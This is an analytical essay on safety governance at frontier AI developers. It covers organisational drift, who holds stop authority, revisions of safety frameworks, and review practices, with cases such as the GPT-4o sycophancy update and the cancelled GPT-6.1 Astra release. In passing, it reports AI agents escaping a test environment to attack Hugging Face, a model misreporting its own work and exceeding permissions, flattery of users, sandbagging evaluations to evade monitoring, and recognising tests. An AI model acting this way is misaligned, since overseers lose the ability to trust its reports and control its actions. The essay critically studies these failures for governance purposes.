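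### Organisations that drifted and survived

All three historical cases ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and say openly that the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they lead to failure. But the investigations happened because of the disasters, so this selection leaves out every organisation that drifted without one. If nine in ten organisations that suffered a catastrophe had drifted beforehand, but so had nine in ten of those that never suffered one, drift would be useless as a warning sign. Nobody has counted how many organisations in the second group drifted. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail, which suggests that drift is common but doesn't show how dangerous it is. Vaughan describes structural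 secrecy as the product of conditions found in all organisations.

At NASA, the words "acceptable risk" appeared on the charts for shuttle parts of every kind, and more than 700 parts had the same danger rating as the boosters. Dulac and colleagues report that at any time the shuttle was flying with over 3,000 waivers on its most critical components. The O-rings and the foam that broke off and fatally struck *Columbia* in 2003 were both accepted flaws, and each destroyed a shuttle. In another essay, Vaughan describes the same gradual slide in both cases and quotes a NASA manager who said of the foam, days after the second accident, "We were comfortable with it." Most of the other waivers did no visible harm. This kind of drift seems to raise the odds of disaster without making it likely in any one year, so the people involved seldom get a timely correction.

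Hindsight distorts the evidence too. Fifteen working engineers took part in the telephone conference before the *Challenger* launch. As Vaughan points out, the Commission called the seven who had opposed the launch to testify, and none of those who had favoured it. The public therefore saw a clash between wise engineers and reckless managers. Anyone who reads the history of an AI company after an accident will be tempted to select evidence in the same way.

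Feynman tried to guard against hindsight by asking whether NASA's main engines, which had worked perfectly on the last flight, would look just as bad as the boosters if examined as closely. To a large extent they did. NASA had originally certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run for twice as long without failure. It then began to test parts instead of whole engines. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the earliest running time at which anyone had found a crack, giving up the twofold safety margin. Finally, it counted a blade as failed only if it had broken right through, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman already knew about the accident, so he was not free of hindsight, but he found drift in rules that had not yet led to a disaster.

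Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no conclusive evidence of drift. The resignations and rewritten safety frameworks are equally consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions. People who test AI models often cannot tell whether odd behaviour is a warning or simply how the model works, whereas an engineer can measure the damage to an O-ring. AI developers are also much more alert to these dangers than NASA or Boeing was, and several employ large safety teams. Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough when the structure stays the same, but concede that this is "easier to assert than to verify". They also admit to treating companies and states too much alike.

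They propose distinguishing drift from learning by comparing successive versions of the frontier safety frameworks and recording what happened before each change. Changes that follow new safety evidence and make thresholds more precise or more demanding suggest learning, while changes that follow rivals' moves and make the wording more permissive suggest drift. Researchers can make this comparison because the old versions are public, but it will not always give a clear answer, since a rival's new model brings competitive pressure and new evidence about capabilities at the same time. Researchers would have to find out what the company knew when it made each change, and companies publish little of that.

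## Deciding who can stop a release and who can change the rules

Lawrence Mulloy managed NASA's booster project and also signed the waivers that let the boosters fly. An AI developer can unintentionally end up with the same arrangement if the people who want a model released by a certain date also judge whether it is safe enough. To avoid this, a company has to settle five things, roughly in this order.

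1. *Name an accountable executive.* One senior person answers for safety decisions, so that nobody can assume someone else has checked. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's frontier safety framework, a Responsible Scaling Officer has this job.
2. *Separate the builders from the people who judge the risk, and both from the auditors.* An evaluator whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to be lenient.
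3. *Give someone the power to halt training as well as release.* A model can do harm before any customer has it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
4. *Provide a route to the board.* It must not pass through the executive whose decision is in dispute. Before the *Challenger* launch, the engineers' doubts stopped with Stanley Reinartz.
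5. *Fix the stopping conditions in advance.* People choose a limit more honestly when they do not yet know which model and which launch date it will affect.

### One release through three lines of defence

Banks and other regulated firms often divide risk work into *three lines of defence*. The people who build or sell something are responsible for its risks, a separate team oversees how they manage them, and internal auditors check both and report to the board of directors. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed this structure for AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). He thought it would expose risks that no team was covering, improve the company's methods for managing risk and help the board oversee executives.

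Suppose a developer plans to release a coding agent on 1 June. The research and product teams test whether it can break into computer systems, and add filters against misuse. The agent succeeds in 3 of 20 test break-ins, under the company's limit of 5, and the head of product signs a statement that the agent is ready for release.

The risk team reports to the chief risk officer, not the head of product. It set the limit before the agent existed, and it checks how the builders ran the tests. The builders gave the agent ten minutes for each break-in, but a patient attacker would give it hours. With more time, the agent succeeds at 7 break-ins. If the chief risk officer has the power to halt the release, she does so. If she can only advise, the chief executive decides, and he must write down his reasons if he goes ahead.

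The internal auditors have no vote on the release. In September they compare what company policy required for the last four releases with what people did. The builders cut the tests short every time, and the risk team always objected. The chief executive overruled the risk team twice, each time in a single line. The auditors report this to the board's audit committee without the chief executive in the room. People who review one release at a time, as NASA's reviewers did with flights, can easily miss such a pattern.

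*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) makes a separate case for internal auditors. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unpredictably and escape notice, copies of the model may spread quickly, and harm is hard to prevent once people are using it. The board therefore depends on the company's methods for finding danger early, but it normally hears about those methods from the executives who run them. Auditors can tell the board which methods do not work, and they can hear from employees who do not trust their managers. The argument relies on evidence from other industries because frontier developers have little experience of internal audit so far.

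### Objections to separating the work

A start-up with thirty employees cannot staff three departments, but it can give the risk role to a founder who has no product duties and hire outside auditors for a few weeks a year. Outsiders are more independent, but the company has to show them its secrets. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats this trade-off as one of four design choices. The others are what the auditors examine, how much technical information they see, and how often they audit. Cost is a weak excuse for a frontier developer to go without auditors, since a good audit team would cost a tiny fraction of one large training run.

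Duplicated work is a more serious complaint at a large company. The builders, the risk team, the auditors and any outside assessors may all ask the same engineer for the same logs in the week before a launch. Schuett accepts that internal audit adds friction and recommends that internal and external checkers coordinate.

The checks can also give false comfort. Many banks had three lines of defence before the 2008 financial crisis. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the system had given them a misplaced sense of security, partly because risk and audit staff lacked the standing to challenge the people who brought in money. Schuett warns that senior managers can capture the auditors too, and that the quality of an audit is limited by the auditors' ability to recognise bad practices. Few people can yet recognise bad practices in frontier AI.

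The best objection to separating safety staff from the development team is that it cuts them off from the research. A risk team that never trains a model may choose the wrong tests, or learn of a problem only when the developers decide to mention it. NASA's outside inspectors had this weakness. A company can reduce it by seating evaluators with the development team and giving them the same access to models and data, while someone outside that team sets the evaluators' pay and receives their findings.

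### Who holds these powers now

OpenAI spreads its rules over several documents. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. Leadership makes the final decision, though AiNews adds that OpenAI expects leadership to follow the group's guidance. OpenAI (2025) also gave a board committee the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, covers changes to that document.

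Anthropic concentrates more of this authority in one place. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts who draft a Risk Report, and colleagues who criticise it |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
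| Who else can intervene | The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release | The board and the Trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead leans heavily on the risks that rivals pose; otherwise they learn of the decision afterwards |
| Who changes the rules | For the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal department runs the process and presents material changes to the committee "for oversight" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust |

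Google DeepMind has published less about who holds which powers. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, since updated, made corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council responsible for approving the company's response to a dangerous model. It did not specify which body made the final decision or who could overrule it.

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the executives responsible for revenue also decide on safety, and the board mainly monitors them. Anthropic's board has more control over the rules because it must approve changes, not just be told about them. But its role in release decisions is unclear, because the policy requires board approval when a comparison with rivals "plays a major role" without specifying who judges that. In practice, the executives who would need the approval oversee the report that presents the comparison.

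The Responsible Scaling Officer also holds an unusual number of roles: proposing changes to the policy, interpreting it, approving decisions under it and receiving reports of breaches, although staff can report to someone else. About once a year, Anthropic commissions outsiders to review whether it followed its procedures, but not whether it made good decisions. It also promises regular internal reviews, but does not promise that the reviewers will report to the board, as Schuett's auditors would.

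### Why stopping is hard even with the power to stop

Some industries let any worker stop a job that looks unsafe. AI companies could copy this for a single training run or a misbehaving agent, because an hour's pause does little harm. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a rule of this kind. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an urgent alert. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

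Halting a whole project is harder. The warning may be subtle, and people rarely look hard for something that would force them to abandon a plan. If the manager stops a project with hundreds of staff, they will want to know what to do next, just when she most needs time to think. If she leaves them to find their own work, some will go on making the model more capable. If she says nothing, they may fear for their jobs and press her to restart. Those who think she is wrong can take what they know to a less careful rival. Any one of these problems can defeat a plan that depends on stopping. The leading researchers therefore need to accept beforehand that they might have to stop, and the company needs to have decided what everyone will do during the halt.

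In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its development over safety for the first time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and examined each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. At that level, its framework requires stronger safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

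OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI had acted before the danger was proven, because it could not rule it out, and had accepted what it called great cost and delays. It moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first, so some staff had useful work during the pause.

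But the same company wrote the new safety requirements, decided that it had met them and restarted the run, all within about three weeks. The attack was also public knowledge, which made stopping easier to justify than after a worrying result that only insiders had seen. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed who made the decision in August, so outsiders cannot tell whether a safety official used their own power to stop the run or persuaded the chief executive to use his.

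### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

A company can also avoid stopping by changing the rule that would require it to stop. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of danger before it had adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes this promise and its replacement on 24 February 2026.

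The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model, meaning roughly one that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor who has one, or soon will, can make a strong case that the danger is contained. If several firms are close together and one of them is careless, Anthropic has not promised to wait, although it would "strongly consider" pausing. In that situation, it would lose the most by keeping a promise to stop, and production pressure would be strongest.

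Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and publicly grades itself against a list of safety goals. Under certain conditions, it must also let outsiders review a report.

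The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw a broken promise, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Many expected Anthropic to keep making some effort, but nothing that would interfere much with its business.

Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, so its argument about them, though serious, was just as available then. It also wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The revision looks more like drift than learning by the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed, because concern about competitors prompted it and the wording became more permissive. The new reports are some evidence of learning. Anthropic can fairly reply that an honest account of what it will do is better than a promise it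 expects to break. That is a good reason to change the text, but the change leaves outsiders with less to rely on.

### Smaller changes to the thresholds

Less well-known amendments raise the same question. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval between tests to six months. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, which is plausible.

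On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its next security standard, ASL-3, had to withstand. It argued that the main danger came from outsiders tricking the model into helping them rather than from employees stealing it. Eight days later, it applied the standard to a model for the first time. The argument may be right, but a company is least able to judge it impartially just before it has to meet the standard.

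The clearest case is the threshold for AI that can automate AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its latest model had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It rewrote the whole policy two weeks later and revised the definition again in April and July. Under the July wording, making progress much faster than it would have been without AI is not enough to cross the threshold if overall progress remains steady. The definition helps determine when Anthropic must wait for competitors and when it must let outsiders review a heavily redacted report.

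Anthropic described the April change as a clarification and acknowledged in July that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". NASA's engineers documented their reasons too, but Anthropic publishes its amendments, so outsiders can compare the versions and object. Some amendments have made the rules stricter. In April 2026, for example, the company gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

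### OpenAI's provision for a riskier rival

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model that has dangerous capabilities but lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that once a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere, strict limits on its own model inconvenience customers without preventing much harm.

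This is sometimes true. If anyone can download a model that writes working attack code, a company achieves little by making its own model refuse. But the argument weakens when many companies use it. Suppose five companies each add a tenth of the original risk. Each can truthfully call its own addition small, but together they have raised the risk by half. The requirement to stay ahead of the rival does not solve this, because a company can stay slightly ahead of the worst firm while standards fall everywhere. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the conditions hold. It did not rely on the provision when it explained why it was pausing Astra or, later, why it was ready to release it. In August 2026 it announced that it would revise the framework, so outsiders will be able to see whether the provision becomes tighter or looser.

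### Safety teams that moved or disappeared

A rule also needs people to enforce it, and OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised those people. In 2023 it set up the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than humans, and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports Leike's complaint about the company's priorities. Leike also wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power, and several people who knew the team's work told journalists that it never received close to the promised share.

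That is better evidence than a resignation alone, because a researcher may leave for many reasons, while a company can measure whether it has kept a pledge of a fifth of its computing power. The staff numbers are less conclusive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of highly capable AI remained by that August. He was a critic of the company, and his figures do not include how many of the others continued the same work elsewhere.

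The Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI formed in 2024, lasted 16 months. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026, moved its members to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam resigned in July. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, also left that month, and OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

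In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this and told TNW that the leaders for each kind of risk all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both accounts describe separate leaders for biological and cyber risks, but they differ on whether that still amounts to one team. The former head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, had moved to narrower work on AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the head of safety systems and the head of Preparedness among the officials who may propose changes to it. Within three months of its publication, the head of safety systems had left the company and the head of Preparedness had changed jobs.

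Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July merger by saying that safety staff would have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. This is a good argument for part of the work, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or designing it so that others can monitor it. The people who do this need to work with the model's builders from the start, because if they arrive a week before launch they can only add a filter.

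The same closeness is a weakness for the people who judge whether the model is safe enough. If the head of research is responsible for both the model and the verdict on it, a bad result becomes a matter for one department to settle. Heidecke's group had helped to align models and had also tested them for dangerous capabilities. The merger probably strengthened the alignment work and made the testing less independent, unless Jain can take a finding to the board's committee without Glaese's consent. OpenAI has not published enough to show whether Jain can.

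TNW argues that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten. The pause in August counts somewhat against the critics, because OpenAI slowed its most important project a few weeks after the merger. But a company that has just had a public failure has unusual reasons to be careful. A better test of the new structure would be a launch that the head of research wants and the head of safety opposes, without the press knowing about it.

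### Anti-patterns in the power to stop

| Anti-pattern | Signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility without authority | The safety officer signs off releases that she argued against, and would take the blame for an accident | Give her a written power to halt, which only the chief executive or the board can lift, with reasons on file |
| A safety team that reports to those it checks | The head of research sets its budget or edits its findings before the board reads them | Leave safeguard builders in research, and move evaluators under an officer with direct access to the board |
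| Promised resources that never arrive | The pledge has no start date, and the team has to bid for computing time against product teams | Reserve the capacity in the budget, and report to the board each quarter how much the team actually used |
| Thresholds that move as they come near | The definition changes while a model close to the limit is in training, and most "clarifications" make it easier to pass | Apply a looser limit only to models whose training has not begun, and require the board's approval |

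The last remedy has a drawback, because some limits are badly designed. Anthropic's three-month testing interval seems to have produced worse tests, and keeping it for another year would have helped nobody. A company that needs to correct a limit quickly can publish its results under both the old rule and the new one. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could have said whether its security met the standard as it stood in March.

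## Making sure decisions are questioned before release

An executive who can stop a release has little reason to do so unless someone has looked hard for problems and told her about them in time. A review before launch can take weeks and fill a long document and still have no chance of changing the decision. American bank supervisors have worked on this problem for longer than AI companies have, and they call a review that can lead to changes *effective challenge*.

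### Effective challenge and its three conditions

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and what their assets are worth, and a flawed model can lose a lot of money before anyone notices. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on this risk in a letter known as SR 11-7. They described effective challenge as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. It depends on three conditions:

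- *Incentives.* The challengers work separately from the developers, and the bank's pay and culture reward them for finding faults.
- *Competence.* They have the technical knowledge to follow the work and criticise it.
- *Influence.* They have enough authority, stature and support from senior managers to make sure that someone acts on what they find.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 letter SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the idea of effective challenge but asks for expertise, independence, and "organizational standing and influence". Replacing incentives with independence leaves a gap, because a tester in a separate department can still own shares that will rise if the launch goes well. The regulators also made the guidance unenforceable and excluded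 generative and agentic AI, which they consider too new. An AI developer that borrows effective challenge from banking therefore has no bank supervisor to check how well it applies the principle. NIST, the American standards institute, still cites SR 11-7 in its online advice on managing AI risk.

A review can look sound even when one condition is missing. Suppose a developer asks three people to review a model that can help with laboratory biology. A virologist understands the tests and has the executives' respect, but the company renews her contract after each successful launch, so she has a reason to describe a borderline result as reassuring. A compliance lawyer can hold up the release and would get credit for finding a fault, but he cannot tell that the testers prompted the model badly, so he just checks that the report has all its sections. A junior evaluator sees the mistake and wants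 it fixed, but she sends her memo to a mailing list that nobody has to answer. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, Thiokol's engineers were in much the same position as the evaluator.

The regulators now also tell banks that the rigour of a review matters more than where the reviewers sit in the organisation. That is reasonable for a bank, which can compare a model's predictions with the loans that went bad. An AI developer has no such record for rare and severe harms, so it must rely more on the reviewers' judgement, which makes their independence more important.

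### Five methods and the evidence for them

To attack the system properly, a *red team* needs both the version that customers will get, with all the safeguards, and a version that does not refuse requests, because refusals can hide what a model can do. Someone outside the product team receives the findings. Each finding needs a named owner and a written answer in which the company says that it has fixed the problem, disputes it, or accepts the risk for stated reasons.

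Red teams also need time, and OpenAI has been accused of giving them too little. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers were getting days to test the company's newest models, compared with months in the past. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests save time in checking for known dangers, but they are less help in finding abilities like those that took two months to discover in GPT-4.

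A *pre-mortem*, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), takes much less effort. The leader asks a team that already knows the plan to imagine that it has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. The leader then goes round the room collecting one reason at a time from each person until the lists run out, and the team uses these reasons to improve the plan. People who would hesitate to criticise a colleague's plan find it easier to explain an imagined failure. An AI developer might ask its staff to imagine that it is six months after launch and the company has just withdrawn the model.

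Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. He cited *Back to the Future* (1989), by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, but its experiments do not quite support this. People who treated an outcome as certain gave fuller and more concrete explanations than people who treated it as possible, but the researchers did not measure whether the explanations were correct. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the pre-mortem. They asked 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic under one of five conditions, which included a pre-mortem, an ordinary critique and a list of pros and cons. The pre-mortem reduced people's confidence in the plan the most. This is useful if a team is overconfident, but the experiment did not show that the doubts were justified or that they led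 to a better plan. The main reason to hold a pre-mortem before a launch is that it takes little time.

Another option is to appoint an *assigned dissenter*, or devil's advocate, to argue against the release. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared this with sincere disagreement in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). Small groups discussed how much compensation to award in an injury case. In some groups, one person sincerely held the minority view. In others, one person was assigned to argue it, using one of three versions of the devil's advocate role. Sincere dissent stimulated more original thinking than any of the three. One likely reason is that a group doesn't need to persuade someone who is only playing a role.

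Sincere dissent can help even when the dissenter is wrong. In an experiment published in 2006, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose between four job candidates. They divided the information so that each person's share pointed to the wrong candidate, and a group could find the best one only by pooling what its members knew. Groups that agreed from the start hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that initially disagreed did better, even when every member preferred a wrong candidate, and did better still when one member already favoured the best one.

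These experiments used invented cases and people with little at stake, so they may not predict how executives behave before a launch. The assigned role also has some value. In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that a devil's advocate led to better decisions than an expert's unchallenged recommendation. But a company should first look for someone who actually doubts the release, for example by asking each reviewer for a private verdict before the meeting and then having whoever is most worried speak first. If nobody has doubts, it can assign the role.

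*Written objections that require written answers* keep doubts from getting lost between meetings. NASA's rules for space flight projects include a formal dissent process in which the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take the document to the next level of management. This would have made it harder for Thiokol's managers to overrule their engineers with the line muted. An AI company can use the same form and require the answer before launch, signed by the person who would otherwise approve the release. If every small complaint needs a signed reply, people will either stop complaining or send the same reply to everyone, so the company should limit the process to objections that would change the decision.

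Finally, a company can set its *release criteria before anyone sees the results*. The best evidence for this comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large American heart disease trials funded by one government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit. After that year, researchers had to register in advance which outcome they would judge a treatment by, and only 2 of 25 trials (8%) found one. Other things also changed, and treatments that beat an already good standard of care may have become harder to find. Still, the size of the fall suggests that researchers who could choose their measure afterwards often chose one that made the treatment look effective.

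If nobody has fixed the pass mark, the number of attempts or the time allowed for each test, a launch team can also try again with different settings after a bad result and stop after a good one. But fixed criteria only cover failures that someone has thought of. In 2025, OpenAI released a model with a failure that its tests did not cover.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By April 2025, GPT-4o was the standard model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already updated its personality and helpfulness several times. The next update made it flatter users and praise bad ideas. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. In the longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company is unusually frank about its decision to launch the update.

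1. *Training.* OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers to which users had given a thumbs-up. The company later concluded that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.
2. *Tests.* The automated evaluations looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version.
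3. *Expert testers.* Staff who tried the model by hand, in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks", were less happy. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery.
4. *Decision.* OpenAI had to choose between positive numbers and the testers' impressions. It went with the numbers.
5. *Release.* The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day.
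6. *Withdrawal.* By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call". The testers were competent enough to notice a problem, and nothing in the account suggests that they had a reason to hide it. They lacked influence, because the company had no rule for what to do when their judgement conflicted with the figures. The figures were also weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had used users' approval both to train the model, in part, and to check it, in part. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well on that check because it flattered them.

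The decision was partly understandable. "Slightly off" is vague, and a company that cancelled a release whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little. But OpenAI had discussed the danger of flattery for some time and had research under way on related problems, and it had not turned any of this into a test that a model must pass before release. The testers' unease was a good reason to postpone the launch for a week, ask them for examples and build such a test. A company should usually respond to this kind of unease by delaying the release to investigate, and then use the findings to decide whether to cancel.

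OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. Someone would have to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add evaluations for flattery, let some users volunteer to try models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The first promise matters most because it gives testers the influence they lacked.

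### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex within days or weeks. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was worse in two ways than GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

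Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. She did say it was less lazy. That improvement may be connected to one of the faults, since a model that tries harder to finish a job has more chances to exceed what the user allowed. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay, but OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it would work on the safety of future models instead, and it next released GPT-6.2.

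The decision is evidence in OpenAI's favour. The company gave up a nearly finished product because researchers found a problem with it. Deception was also one of the faults that OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat as grounds for blocking a launch. The case was easier than GPT-4o, however, because the tests themselves gave bad results, so nobody had to challenge good results on the basis of a feeling.

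The timing also made it easier. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A failed launch that week would have been particularly embarrassing. But OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer conference, normally a good time to show a new model.

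One refusal to release a model is only weak evidence to an outsider that a company is strict. Suppose a strict company blocks one release in ten and a lax one blocks one in fifty. The chance of exactly one refusal in ten releases is about 39% for the strict company and 17% for the lax one, so that result favours strictness by only 2.3 to 1. These rates are invented, but the evidence would stay weak under many other plausible rates. Outsiders would learn more from how often reviewers had objected and what happened each time. OpenAI has not published the scores that GPT-6.1 Astra failed on, or said whether it set the pass marks beforehand.

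David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned within days of the decision. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. This is one person's judgement, and OpenAI answered that it was tightening security and improving its monitoring. But a single cancelled launch does not refute his complaint, since he was writing about the company's usual pace.

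OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, on 17 November, seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the findings. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, a form of the dishonesty that had contributed to GPT-6.1's cancellation. Without comparable figures for GPT-6.1, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the problem was much smaller this time or the company accepted more of it.

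Comparing each model with the one before catches sudden declines, but a new model can match a poor predecessor and still be unsafe. Mowshowitz thought GPT-6 Astra "pretty misaligned" to begin with. If a company also tolerates small declines, each release can lower the standard for the next, as happened at NASA each time it accepted O-ring damage.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence on a model's safety is unclear, the model will be released if those opposing release must show that it is unsafe, but delayed if those proposing it must show that it is safe.

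Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues for the second default. Ordinary AI research tries to show that a system can do something, for which a single success may be enough, but safety researchers need evidence that a system will not do something, even when an attacker or an unfamiliar situation pushes it to. Some possible harms are irreversible, so nobody can responsibly test the system until it fails and learn from the result. Navaie wants stronger evidence where the harm would be worse or harder to undo. Civil aviation already works this way, with designers aiming for a chance of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. Navaie does not propose that figure for AI, because nobody has the accident records needed to calculate it.

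Unlike an aircraft, an AI model may behave well because it has worked out that it is being tested, which is another reason for caution. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did. As models get better at recognising tests, a clean result becomes weaker evidence of safety, and critics who must prove danger from test results have a harder job.

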